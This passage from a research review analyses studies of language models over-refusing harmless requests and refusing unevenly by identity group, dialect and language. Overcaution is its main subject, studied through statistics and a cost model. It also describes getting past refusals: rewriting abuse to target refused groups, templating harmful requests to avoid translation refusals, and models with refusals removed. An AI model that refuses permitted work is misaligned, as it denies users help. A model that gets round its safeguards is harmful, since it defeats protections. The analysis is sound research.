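- OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 toxic ones.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them.
- ToxiGen has about 251,000 machine-generated statements about 13 groups, half of them toxic.
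- BOLD has 7,201 harmless sentence openings taken from Wikipedia.

Llama-3.3-70B labelled the responses. The table shows the two error rates for five models on the larger test sets.

| Model | OR-Bench, harmless refused | OR-Bench, harmful compliance | ToxiGen, benign refused | ToxiGen, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 17.08% | 0.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 8.61% | 0.11% |
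| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 3.32% | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.93% | 0.22% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 50.04% | 4.22% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was practically zero (−0.032). The researchers conclude that a model's over-refusal rate does not predict how often it complies with harmful requests.

That conclusion depends heavily on one model. The published OR-Bench figures reproduce the correlation of −0.032 when Llama-3.3-70B, the judge, is excluded. Without Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures, the correlation becomes about −0.40. Among the remaining 20 models, those that refused more harmless requests tended to comply with fewer harmful ones. Twenty models are too few to rule out chance, but the results fit a loose trade-off at least as well as no trade-off. A model can still do well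 on both measures, as Qwen2.5-7B did.

The audit also concludes that refusal behaviour is stable within a family of models. This holds for three generations of small Qwen models, which refused between 2.7% and 3.3% of ToxiGen's benign statements. The pattern is less clear in Llama, where the rate rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 17.1% in Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B.

#### Which groups the models over-refuse and under-protect

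Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign ToxiGen statements about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, its two highest rates. Its average was 8.61%.

Al Hasan and Biswas also report that models protected disabled people from attacks much less well than they protected prominent racial and religious groups. Their detailed results support this for Airavata, which complied with 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any model and group. The results don't support it as a general pattern, because harmful compliance averaged over the other models was 0.36% for mental disability, 0.39% for Jewish people and 0.47% for women. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.06% of toxic prompts about mental disability and 0.19% of those about Jewish people.

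Differences this small also depend on the judge. A second judge, Qwen2.5-32B, agreed closely with the first about over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but poorly about harmful compliance (0.356). The second judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 1.12%, ten times the first judge's figure. One of the researchers checked 50 responses by hand. These were reportedly cases in which the two judges disagreed, but that can't be true of all 50, because the human labels matched one judge 47 times and the other 41 times.

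#### Refusing a statement

One benign ToxiGen item ends with "I am proud to be Jewish". Llama-3-8B answered that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. This is a mistake, but it isn't quite a refusal, because the statement contained no request. A sensible reply could be a friendly comment or a question about what the user wanted.

The same difficulty arises with BOLD, whose items are unfinished sentences. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) quotes one that reads "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". A model might complete the sentence, explain social anarchism or ask for the rest. The audit's judges were told to count a response as a refusal if it declined to answer or evaded the prompt, so some of them may have counted a request for the rest of the sentence as a refusal.

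The 16.32% figure therefore does not measure how often Llama-3.1-8B would refuse ordinary requests about Jewish people. The same model refused only 0.53% of items on BOLD. Comparing groups is more informative, because the model should misread what the user wants about equally often whichever group a statement describes. This comparison is still imperfect, since ToxiGen does not repeat the same sentence for every group.

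For toxic statements, the uncertainty affects the harmful compliance rate. A model can respond to a hateful statement by arguing with it, and the audit counts that as safe compliance. Low harmful compliance on ToxiGen therefore shows that a model rarely endorses or extends hateful statements, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would write one when asked.

#### Adjusting for the mix of prompts

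Comparing groups by their overall refusal rates can mislead if a test contains more toxic prompts about some groups than about others. Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 5% of benign prompts, whichever group they name. In one group's set, 70% of prompts are toxic, and in another's, 30% are:

Group A: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%

Group B: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%

The model seems to refuse prompts about group A twice as often, although it treats the groups identically. To remove this effect, Al Hasan and Biswas recalculate each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of prompts:

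Adjusted refusal rate = P(refusal | group, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | group, benign) × P(benign)

Here P(toxic) and P(benign) are the shares of toxic and benign prompts in the whole test. With an even mix, the result for both groups is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%.

The audit then subtracts the adjusted rate from the observed one to get Δ, which in the example is +9 points for group A and −9 for group B. Δ measures how far the mix of prompts distorted each group's observed rate. In their appendix, the researchers describe a positive Δ as over-protection, but this is a misreading, because the model in the example over-protects neither group. A comparison of how a model treats two groups should use their adjusted rates.

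In ToxiGen the correction is small because the test is almost evenly balanced for each group. The largest value in the appendix is 1.16 points, for prompts about physical disability in Llama-3-8B. The main text mentions 2.16 points for Teuken, a European model, but the largest value for Teuken in the appendix is 0.88. The correction doesn't change the 16.32% and 11.52% figures, which already cover only benign prompts. It also can't help if the benign statements about one group are more borderline than those about another.

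### Refusing harmful requests about some groups and not others

The adjustment is unnecessary when the same requests name every group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) turned 800 harmful requests into templates with a blank for the target and filled the blank with each of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality. They sent all 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, testing Gemini once with its adjustable safety filter off and once with it on.

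The researchers sorted responses into refusals, partial refusals (which give the harmful content with a disclaimer) and compliance. In a random sample of 500 responses, 86% were refusals, 9.6% partial refusals and 3.8% compliance. Llama complied about twice as often as the other models, and turning on Gemini's filter made little difference.

The groups that the models refused most and least often were fairly consistent:

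| Attribute | Most refused | Least refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jewish | Taoist |

Refusal rates for requests about Muslims were high in all the models and close to those for Jews, while rates for atheists and Christians were low. Among sexual orientations, the models complied most often with requests targeting heterosexual people. The one exception to the overall pattern was gender in GPT-4o, where the differences were not statistically significant.

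With thousands of responses, even slight differences can be statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more than its significance. Cramér's V measures this size and can be estimated from the published chi-square statistics. It is 0 if the response doesn't depend on the group and 1 if the group determines the response. For three response types and n responses, V = √(χ² / 2n). Assuming that all 800 templates entered each test, V was highest for gender in Llama, at 0.33, and between 0.16 and 0.23 for nationality. The group named therefore had a modest influence, and the rest of the request mattered more.

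Khorramrouz and Levy also combined attributes to make 24 intersectional groups, such as Mexican men, and tested GPT-4o and Llama on half the templates. When they combined a highly refused group with a rarely refused one, the refusal rate usually stayed close to that of the highly refused group. Adding "transgender" to a rarely refused nationality or religion often raised refusals sharply, and GPT-4o refused requests naming some of these combinations more often than requests naming only transgender people. But combining two highly refused groups, as in "Mexican transgender men", usually gave a rate between those of the two groups. One sensitive term therefore seems to produce most of the effect. If each term simply added to a harmfulness score, combining two highly refused groups should have led to more refusals than either group alone.

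Selective refusal can also weaken protection for the groups a model seems to protect most. After Llama wrote abuse about one group, the researchers asked it to adapt the text to a group it had refused to target. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 500 attempts, and one judged 94% successful and the other 85%. They often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded, partly because some rewrites were much milder than the original.

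### Refusing to clean up hate speech

The two effects are hard to tell apart when a harmless task involves harmful text. In detoxification, for example, a user gives the model an abusive message and asks it to rewrite the message politely. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models this task on three English collections of toxic posts. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, including responses that completed the task but added moral advice.

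Mixtral, an open model, refused 3.7% of the texts in one collection and 32.5% in another, HateXplain. The researchers suggest that HateXplain led to more refusals because its texts mention many more groups. Swear words seem to matter less, since only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain texts contained any.

To compare groups, they divided each category's share of the refusals by its share of all the texts. This is equivalent to dividing refusal rates:

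Bias ratio = refusal rate for texts in the category / overall refusal rate

On average across models and collections, the refusal rate for texts about nationality was 1.63 times the overall rate. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.99 for ability. Gender and sex had the lowest ratio, 0.81.

These ratios don't isolate the effect of naming a group. Refusal rates also rose with toxicity, and posts attacking nationalities may be more toxic than posts attacking women. An adjustment like the one in the 21-model audit, using several levels of toxicity, would help separate the two explanations.

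#### The comparison with Chinese

Im and colleagues repeated the test on toxic texts in five other languages. GPT-4o mini refused to detoxify only 0.44% of the Chinese texts, the lowest rate in the study. Refusal rates were highest in Spanish, where Gemma-2-9B refused more than 40% of the texts. Because each language had its own collection of texts, these differences could come from the texts as much as from the language.

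In a further experiment on the same texts, the researchers translated HateXplain from English into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify the Chinese version, and translated the result back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. They present this as a cheap way to reduce over-refusal, but attribute the low refusal rates in Chinese to a failure to detect unsafe content. If they are right, the over-refusals disappear for the same reason that models fail to refuse many translated harmful requests.

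Translation might also have softened the insults before they reached GPT-4o mini, in which case the language itself would explain less of the drop. The study doesn't measure how toxic the final English texts were, so it is unclear how well the method fulfills the user's request.

### "Gay", "straight" and the luck of a single run

Image generators show a similar unevenness, with a complication that affects all such comparisons. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two commercial models to alter 1,002 computer-generated faces. Each request was to make the person look Hispanic, Asian, Black or White and either gay or straight, for eight combinations per face.

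OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused about 24% of the 8,016 requests, and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image refused five. OpenAI's model refused requests with the word "gay" more often than those with "straight", and it refused more often for Asian and Hispanic than for Black and White. Its refusal rate also ranged from 17% to 30% depending on the source of the faces.

These refusals may not be mistakes, because making a face "look gay" requires relying on stereotypes. Image classifiers could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy. But making a face "look straight" relies on stereotypes too, so the same policy should apply to both words. This is therefore closer to selective refusal than to over-refusal.

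The researchers also sent identical requests five times. Google's model behaved consistently, while OpenAI's sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. This matters for any comparison based on a single response. If a model refuses a certain kind of request with probability q regardless of the group, two versions will still get different outcomes with probability:

P(different outcomes) = 2q(1 − q)

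If a model has a 25% chance of refusing each of two prompts, independently, it will refuse exactly one of them 37.5% of the time. A screenshot in which a model refuses to joke about Mexicans and then jokes about the French is therefore weak evidence of bias. Khorramrouz and Levy ran each prompt only once, so individual pairs in their data are also weak evidence, but chance can't easily explain a consistent difference over 800 templates.

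Wording can affect refusals more than the group named. In a related experiment, Datta and colleagues asked OpenAI's model to make people look as though they had a criminal record. It refused 79.3% of these requests when the person was to look Black, compared with 17.3% when the person was to have no record. When the researchers added an instruction to leave out text, placards and mugshot styling, the two models complied with more than 97% of requests. The requests still asked for a face that suggested criminality, so the earlier refusals had depended largely on something other than the stereotype.

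### Whether extra caution is worth its cost

There is a reasonable case for refusing more readily when a request names a group that people often attack. Such requests may be harmful more often, and the harm may be greater because abuse adds to hostility the group already faces. According to FBI figures cited by Datta and colleagues, about one in five hate crimes in the United States targets LGBTQ+ people. An insulting essay about Canadians is unlikely to add to comparable hostility.

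A simple model shows what follows from this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request, and C the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)

If answering a harmful request does nine times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If abuse of a particular group does twice as much harm, the threshold falls to about 5%. But refusing a harmless request may also do more harm when it concerns this group. If that harm doubles too, the threshold returns to 10%.

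There are good reasons to think C is higher. People who write harmless messages containing the words "gay" or "Muslim" are often gay or Muslim themselves, so the mistakes fall disproportionately on the people the caution is meant to protect. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every prompt containing "killing" is only annoying, but one that refuses prompts containing certain identity terms can deepen existing inequalities. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a bank's chatbot that won't deal with a customer named Mohammed. In detoxification, where someone asks the model to remove an attack on a group from a text, a refusal leaves the attack in place.

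The effect also depends on how a system is used, as Dixon and colleagues noted about their classifier. If a website deletes every comment with a high toxicity score, people who write about being gay are more likely to have their comments deleted. If it uses the scores to decide which comments moderators should read first, the same people may have their comments published sooner.

The argument for caution is strongest for ambiguous requests, where p is close to the threshold. It can't justify refusing to write a statement of pride in being Jewish, where p is close to zero. It also can't justify agreeing to write that Canadians are unfit for senior jobs, because refusing that request too would lose little.

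The audit found little evidence that extra refusals provide extra protection. Llama-3.1-8B refused benign statements about Jewish people more often than those about any other group, yet its rate of harmful compliance on toxic statements about them was the second-highest of the 13 groups. The compliance rates are tiny and depend on the judge, so the ranking may not be reliable. But Qwen2.5-7B refused fewer than half as many benign ToxiGen statements as Llama-3.1-8B, and by the same judge's labels it also complied with fewer toxic ones.

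## Refusals that depend on how users write or who they say they are

In those experiments, the group was the subject of the request. It can also be the group that the user belongs to. Some users state an identity outright, as in "I am a Black male". Others signal one by the way they write, for example in African American English, a variety of English with grammatical rules of its own. (One of these rules lets speakers leave out "is", as in "she working today".)

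Stated identity and dialect need separate comparisons:

Stated-identity effect = P(refusal | request with biography A) − P(refusal | same request with biography B)

Dialect effect = P(refusal | request in dialect) − P(refusal | same request in standard English)

The dialect comparison only works if neither version includes a biography. Otherwise, a difference in refusals could come from the biography instead of the dialect.

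### What users say about themselves

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, ran an early test of how stated identity affects refusals in GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. They had the model write short self-introductions for users of different ages, genders, ethnic groups and political views, and for fans of every National Football League team. Each conversation opened with one of these introductions, followed by a request for either restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests, or a left-leaning or right-leaning political argument.

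The political results were the clearest. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of right-leaning requests from self-described liberals and 44% of the same requests from self-described conservatives. For left-leaning requests, it refused 40% from liberals and 68% from conservatives. A user's stated politics made no significant difference to how often it refused requests for restricted information.

GPT-3.5 also seemed to infer users' politics from other details. For each introduction, the researchers checked whether the pattern of refusals looked more like the one for conservatives or the one for liberals. By this measure, older users came out as more conservative than younger ones, men than women, and White users than Black users, as in American surveys. The more conservative a football team's real fans were, the more GPT-3.5 tended to treat a user who supported that team as a conservative (correlation 0.42).

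When asked for restricted information, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. These differences are less certain because each group had only five introductions. These refusal rates also differed significantly between two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, so some of the gap between groups may come from the content of the particular introductions. The researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some users and answered for others, so identity probably mattered more in this test than in ordinary use.

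When users introduced themselves, GPT-3.5 refused as often overall, but it used fewer stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and was more likely to change the subject gently. Searching only for stock phrases would have wrongly suggested that users can reduce refusals by introducing themselves.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) studied how a user's education, command of English and country of origin affect a model's answers. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The questions were harmless, so withholding an answer was a mistake. Claude withheld information more often from users described as less educated. Across the three models, performance was worst for less educated users who were also non-native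 speakers of English. Some of the biographies used blunt phrases, such as "very uneducated", that most people would not write about themselves.

The term used for an identity can affect refusals as much as the identity itself. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) examined identities assigned to the model, not the user. Gemma-7B refused 28.73% of the time when told to answer as a "black person" and 3.00% of the time as an "african american person". On questionnaires about attitudes, GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse when assigned the identity "homosexual person" as when assigned "gay person". A test that uses only one label for a group may therefore give a poor estimate of how a model treats that group in general.

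### Why dialect could raise or lower refusals

Several findings suggest that writing in a dialect should make refusals more likely. In 2019, Sap and colleagues showed that hate-speech detection was biased against African American English, and that tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labeled "offensive". A model trained on such labels could learn to treat features of the dialect as signs of harm, much as toxicity classifiers did with the word "gay". In 2025, Deas and colleagues found that automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from pretraining text. The dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections.

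But scarce training data could also lower refusal rates, as it seems to in low-resource languages. A model trained on little African American English, and on hardly any examples of refusals in it, may answer a harmful request in the dialect that it would refuse in standard English. The effect should be smaller than in Yoruba, since the dialect shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with standard English.

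Reward models, which score responses during preference tuning, provide some evidence about that later stage. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers then converted the prompts and responses into African American English, using rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation. All 17 models became worse at picking the preferred response. Their accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

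All 17 also scored the converted responses lower than the originals. Results were mixed for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written, mostly tweets and standard English versions of them. Nine reward models scored the African American English higher, six scored the standard English higher, and two showed no significant preference. The reward models may therefore have been penalising awkward text as well as dialect in the converted responses. Linguistics students who speak African American English had rated the naturalness of the spelling rules at only about 3 out of 5. However, the human-written texts had no prompts and didn't resemble a chatbot's responses, so the comparison is imperfect.

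A low score for a response in African American English mainly encourages a model to reply in standard English, whatever the user writes. It doesn't imply that the model will refuse users who write in the dialect. The drop in accuracy is more relevant to refusals, but Mire and colleagues give examples of reward models favouring a refusal only in standard English and of the reverse. When a prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model favoured a refusal in standard English but a made-up PIN in the dialect. Another favoured a sympathetic answer in standard English and a flat refusal in the dialect when the prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down.

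### Safety filters that read the prompt

Some products also run a user's text through a separate safety filter. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested three such filters on prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless standard English prompts in five other varieties of English. The table shows the percentage of prompts each filter flagged, in standard English and then in African American English. Selectivity is the share of harmful prompts flagged minus the share of harmless ones.

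| Filter | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 71.6 → 88.1 | 15.6 → 32.4 | 56.0 → 55.7 |
| LatentGuard | 37.3 → 52.4 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 33.5 → 44.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 30.0 → 26.9 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 29.8 → 26.8 |

NSFW-T, an open classifier, flagged twice as many harmless prompts when they were written in African American English. It also caught more harmful ones, and its ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. LatentGuard became more selective. It is meant to flag toxic prompts, though Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging them. OpenAI's filter caught slightly less harmful content in the dialect and treated harmless prompts almost the same.

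The effect of dialect varied as much across the other English varieties as it did across filters. NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of harmless prompts in Chicano English but only 8.0% in Jamaican English, about half its rate for standard English.

To check whether the filters were reacting to any unfamiliar text, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The errors had much less effect than dialect on how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts. Unfamiliarity is therefore an unlikely explanation, but changes in content could still explain the difference. In one harmless prompt about a skateboarder, a "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff" in the African American English version, and the toxicity score rose from 0.05 to 0.92, possibly because of the word "sick". The researchers translated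 every prompt back into standard English and found little change in overall toxicity or meaning, but no speakers of the dialects checked the prompts.

They also trained a classifier of the same type on standard English alone. Its rate of flagging harmless prompts differed between standard English and the other varieties by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training examples came from the other varieties, the difference fell to 0.1 points. Such a small amount of data may not work as well outside the experiment, because the training and test prompts came from the same sources and translator, and the classifier separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly.

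### Stated identity and dialect in one experiment

*Dialect vs Demographics*, by Haq and Saldías, is the most direct test of how stated identity and dialect affect a chatbot's refusals. They took 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics from BOLD, the collection of Wikipedia sentence openings. They asked two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, to write a one-sentence response to each, using six versions of the instruction:

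- Three versions were in standard English and began with a biography: "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean".
- Two had no biography and used African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.
- One was in standard English with no biography.

Qwen never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma. The table covers 2,201 responses to each version. In a hard refusal, the model openly says that it can't or won't answer. In a soft refusal, it fails to do the task in some other way, such as by asking for the full prompt.

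| Version | Hard refusals | Soft refusals | Total as a share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 7 | 630 | 28.9% |
| Stated White identity | 15 | 440 | 20.7% |
| Stated Singaporean identity | 6 | 408 | 18.8% |
| African American English | 3 | 116 | 5.4% |
| Singlish | 2 | 16 | 0.8% |
| Standard English, no biography | 5 | 95 | 4.5% |

Haq and Saldías estimate that, after adjusting for differences between prompts, stating a Black identity raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points more than stating a White one. This is their firmest result, because those two versions differ by a single word. But stating a White identity also raised refusals, from 4.5% without a biography to 20.7%, so about two-thirds of the increase seen with the Black identity also appeared with the White one.

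#### Whether dialect lowered refusals

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect sharply lowers refusals, and call this a "dialect jailbreak". For African American English, their conclusion rests on a comparison with the stated Black identity. That comparison changes two things at once, because the dialect version also has no biography. The standard English version without a biography makes it possible to separate them:

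28.9 − 5.4 = (28.9 − 4.5) + (4.5 − 5.4)

23.5 = 24.4 − 0.9

Removing the biography lowered the refusal rate by 24.4 points, while switching from standard English to African American English raised it by 0.9 points. Removing the biography therefore accounts for the whole net drop. The 0.9-point increase could easily be chance. If the two versions' refusals were independent, a difference of 19 or more refusals would arise about one time in five even if the dialect had no effect.

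The study's regression has the same problem. It groups the three versions without a biography as "implicit", although one of them contains no dialect. The main coefficient for implicit dialect corresponds to a fall of about 98% in the odds of refusal. Because the White identity is the baseline, that coefficient compares standard English without a biography to a stated White identity, and doesn't measure the effect of dialect. Multiplying the published odds ratios gives that effect. For sentences about gender without a biography, the odds of refusal are about 1.8 times as high (8.01 × 0.23) in African American English as in standard English.

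Without a biography of the user, Gemma refused 18 times in Singlish and 100 times in standard English, a gap too large to be chance. Its refusal rate was 18 points lower with Singlish and no biography than with standard English and a biography saying the user was Singaporean. Removing the biography accounts for about 14 of those points, and switching to Singlish for about 4.

Still, the Singlish result comes from a single instruction, which ended "You write one short sentence answer for this prompt can". This may have been a clearer order to the model than the standard English instruction. The 2,201 responses, which all shared that instruction, give a precise estimate of its effect but little evidence about Singlish in general.

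Neither dialect instruction was very natural. Haq and Saldías say their Singlish uses the particle "lah", dropped subjects and an emphatic "one", but the published instruction has "leh" instead of "lah", keeps its subjects, and uses "one" only as a number. The African American English instruction includes "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which looks like a typing error. In both cases, the sentence the model had to respond to was in standard English. The researchers acknowledge that the dialect features are synthetic, and present their results as reactions to particular cues, not as a measure of how models treat real speakers.

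#### What the soft refusals were

Of the 1,743 responses that counted as refusals, 1,705 (97.82%) were soft. Many asked for the full prompt, which is a reasonable response to an unfinished sentence such as "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical". The researchers searched for refusals using phrases such as "please provide" and "I don't understand". Two reviewers checked 504 responses and found that the search had flagged none that did the task. But they used the same broad definition of refusal, so their check doesn't show that safety tuning caused the responses.

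Haq and Saldías argue that a genuine need for clarification would affect all six versions equally, because the sentences were the same. They also found 706 sentences that Gemma completed in some versions and not in others. This is good evidence that the biography changed Gemma's behaviour, and that "Black" changed it more than "White". It is weaker evidence for their explanation that naming an identity activates a safety mechanism. A biography may instead make the exchange more like a conversation, in which a model is more likely to ask questions. Gemma completed the sentence for one user who had stated a Black identity, then wished the user luck with their sales work.

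Someone who states a Black identity and has to answer extra questions about the request gets worse service, whatever the cause. But being asked for the rest of a sentence is a much smaller problem than being denied help, and a combined refusal rate does not separate the two. The stated White identity had the most hard refusals, 15 against 7 for the Black identity, although these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

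"Jailbreak" is also a misleading name for the drop, because the task was harmless and refusing it was a mistake. Haq and Saldías do report a possible safety concern, that responses to dialect were less "sanitised". They used a classifier to score, from 0 to 1, how negatively each response portrayed people, and compared this with the original Wikipedia text. Relative to the matching White version, responses were 0.005 less negative for the stated Black identity and 0.006 more negative for African American English. A reader would find it hard to notice differences this small. The researchers leave open whether dialect would help a malicious request succeed.

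### Refusing to judge people by their tweets

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 real tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version written by a crowdworker. To measure stereotypes, they asked three models to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They also recorded refusals.

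Only Llama-3.1-8B refused often. When given one tweet at a time, it refused to rate 42% of those in African American English and 39% of those in standard English. A 3-point gap is close to what chance could produce with this many tweets. When given both versions together, it refused 11% of the time for each. The two tweets were part of the same request, and a refusal would normally cover both, so the equal rates are not evidence of fair treatment.

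Llama's refusals usually cited rules against profiling or judging individuals. Declining to rate a stranger's stupidity from a tweet is arguably the right response, so a higher refusal rate here doesn't mean worse service. The other two models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, almost never refused but still rated the dialects differently. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions together, it rated the African American English tweets 4.11 on average for "unsophistication", compared with 2.70 for the standard English ones.

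#### Fairness fine-tuning

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to make Llama's ratings more equal with counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the same output for two versions of a text that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter. They used the scores Llama had given the standard English version of each tweet as the correct answers for both versions.

Refusals fell to 5.46% for African American English and 2.85% for standard English. The training didn't target refusals, but every example taught the model to respond with scores, so a large fall is unsurprising. The gap between the dialects narrowed only slightly, from 3 percentage points to 2.6. It grew in relative terms, because Llama was now almost twice as likely to refuse a tweet in African American English as one in standard English.

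It is doubtful that this improved the model. Llama refused far less often to rate strangers on laziness and stupidity, while the difference between its ratings for the two dialects shrank for only about half the traits. The paper is also inconsistent about which traits improved. Its introduction lists intelligence and articulation among them, but its detailed results show that the differences on both grew in the tests where the model rated tweets one at a time.

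### How little evidence comes from natural dialect

Almost none of these results come from people writing to a chatbot in their own dialect. Haq and Saldías used one synthetic instruction for each dialect, and Kim and colleagues used machine translations. Kondapally and colleagues used real tweets, as did Mire and colleagues in part of their study, but only as texts for a model to score. These last two studies drew on the same 2,019 tweets, so they are not fully independent.

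Synthetic dialect may be a poor substitute for dialect that people wrote, given how differently the reward models scored rule-based conversions and human-written text. In 2024, Fleisig and colleagues instead gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages that native speakers had written in ten varieties of English. They found that the models responded worse to some varieties, but their study was about response quality, not refusals.

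The evidence is most limited for harmful requests, since none of these studies gave a chatbot the same harmful requests in both a dialect and standard English. The closest comparison is the Nigerian Pidgin test by Anyanwu and colleagues, where one model gave more harmful answers in Pidgin than in English but refused about as often in both.

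## Multilingual safety data as a remedy

Fairness fine-tuning barely narrowed the gap between dialects in Llama's refusals. Attempts to close the gap between languages have worked better. If a model has seen few refusals in Swahili, for example, most of these attempts add some to its training data. Developers have to find the examples and check what else the extra training changed.

### Translated, adapted and native examples

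Translation is the cheapest source of multilingual safety data. Developers machine-translate harmful English requests and the matching refusals, then add the results to the training data. This gives every language the same coverage, but only of the subjects in the English data. A model trained this way may learn to decline a Swahili request to praise the Ku Klux Klan without ever being trained on one about an armed group in East Africa.

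Translation is also harder to automate than it sounds, because safety-tuned models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, got round this by taking the harm out first:

1. A model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance".
2. It translates the resulting template, which is now harmless.
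3. It fills the blanks in the target language with generic harmful terms, with local groups and events, or with harmless terms.

The harmless fillings provide a matched set of ordinary requests, which most safety datasets lack. The method turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million prompts in 44 languages.

People can also write or check the requests themselves. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, released the Aya red-teaming dataset, the first human-annotated collection of adversarial prompts in eight languages. It separates global harms, such as instructions for making a weapon, from local ones, such as a caste-based slur, which a model can recognise only with some knowledge of the place. The researchers used it to test supervised fine-tuning and DPO, varying the share of safety examples in the training data.

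*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) combined local content with translation for Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Grok 3 generated scenarios in English, each for a particular country, and people from that country rated how plausible and authentic they were. Grok then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario, with suitable responses. Three native speakers labelled every prompt, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. The scenarios are local, but the prompts were first written in English, so the dataset may still not reflect how people would phrase such requests in Wolof or Twi.

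Developers can use any of these requests for supervised fine-tuning or for preference tuning. In DPO, each request x comes with a safe response and a harmful one, and training widens the reward gap between them:

Reward gap = β × [log(π(safe | x) / π₀(safe | x)) − log(π(harmful | x) / π₀(harmful | x))]

Loss = −log σ(reward gap)

Here π is a response's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the scale. English-only DPO widens the gap for English requests and relies on cross-lingual transfer for other languages, while multilingual DPO widens it directly in each language.

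### RefusEU

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) compares these two approaches. Its dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. One model wrote harmful requests in each language, another wrote refusals, and a version of Llama 70B with its refusals disabled wrote the harmful responses. Each language has 2,889 preference pairs for training and 1,400 requests for testing.

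To measure the effect of the training itself, they started from 8B and 70B Llama models whose refusals other developers had disabled by removing the refusal direction. They then trained these models with DPO on four mixes of languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to a harmful response, averaged first over all 12 languages and then over Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The researchers call these six languages low-resource, although all six have far more text online than Yoruba or Khmer.

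| Training data | Pairs | 8B, all 12 | 70B, all 12 | 8B, six low-resource | 70B, six low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 0 | 59.38 | 67.93 | 58.99 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 5.12 | 3.29 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 2.89 | 3.85 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.01 | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 3.52 | 0.47 | 5.98 | 0.77 |

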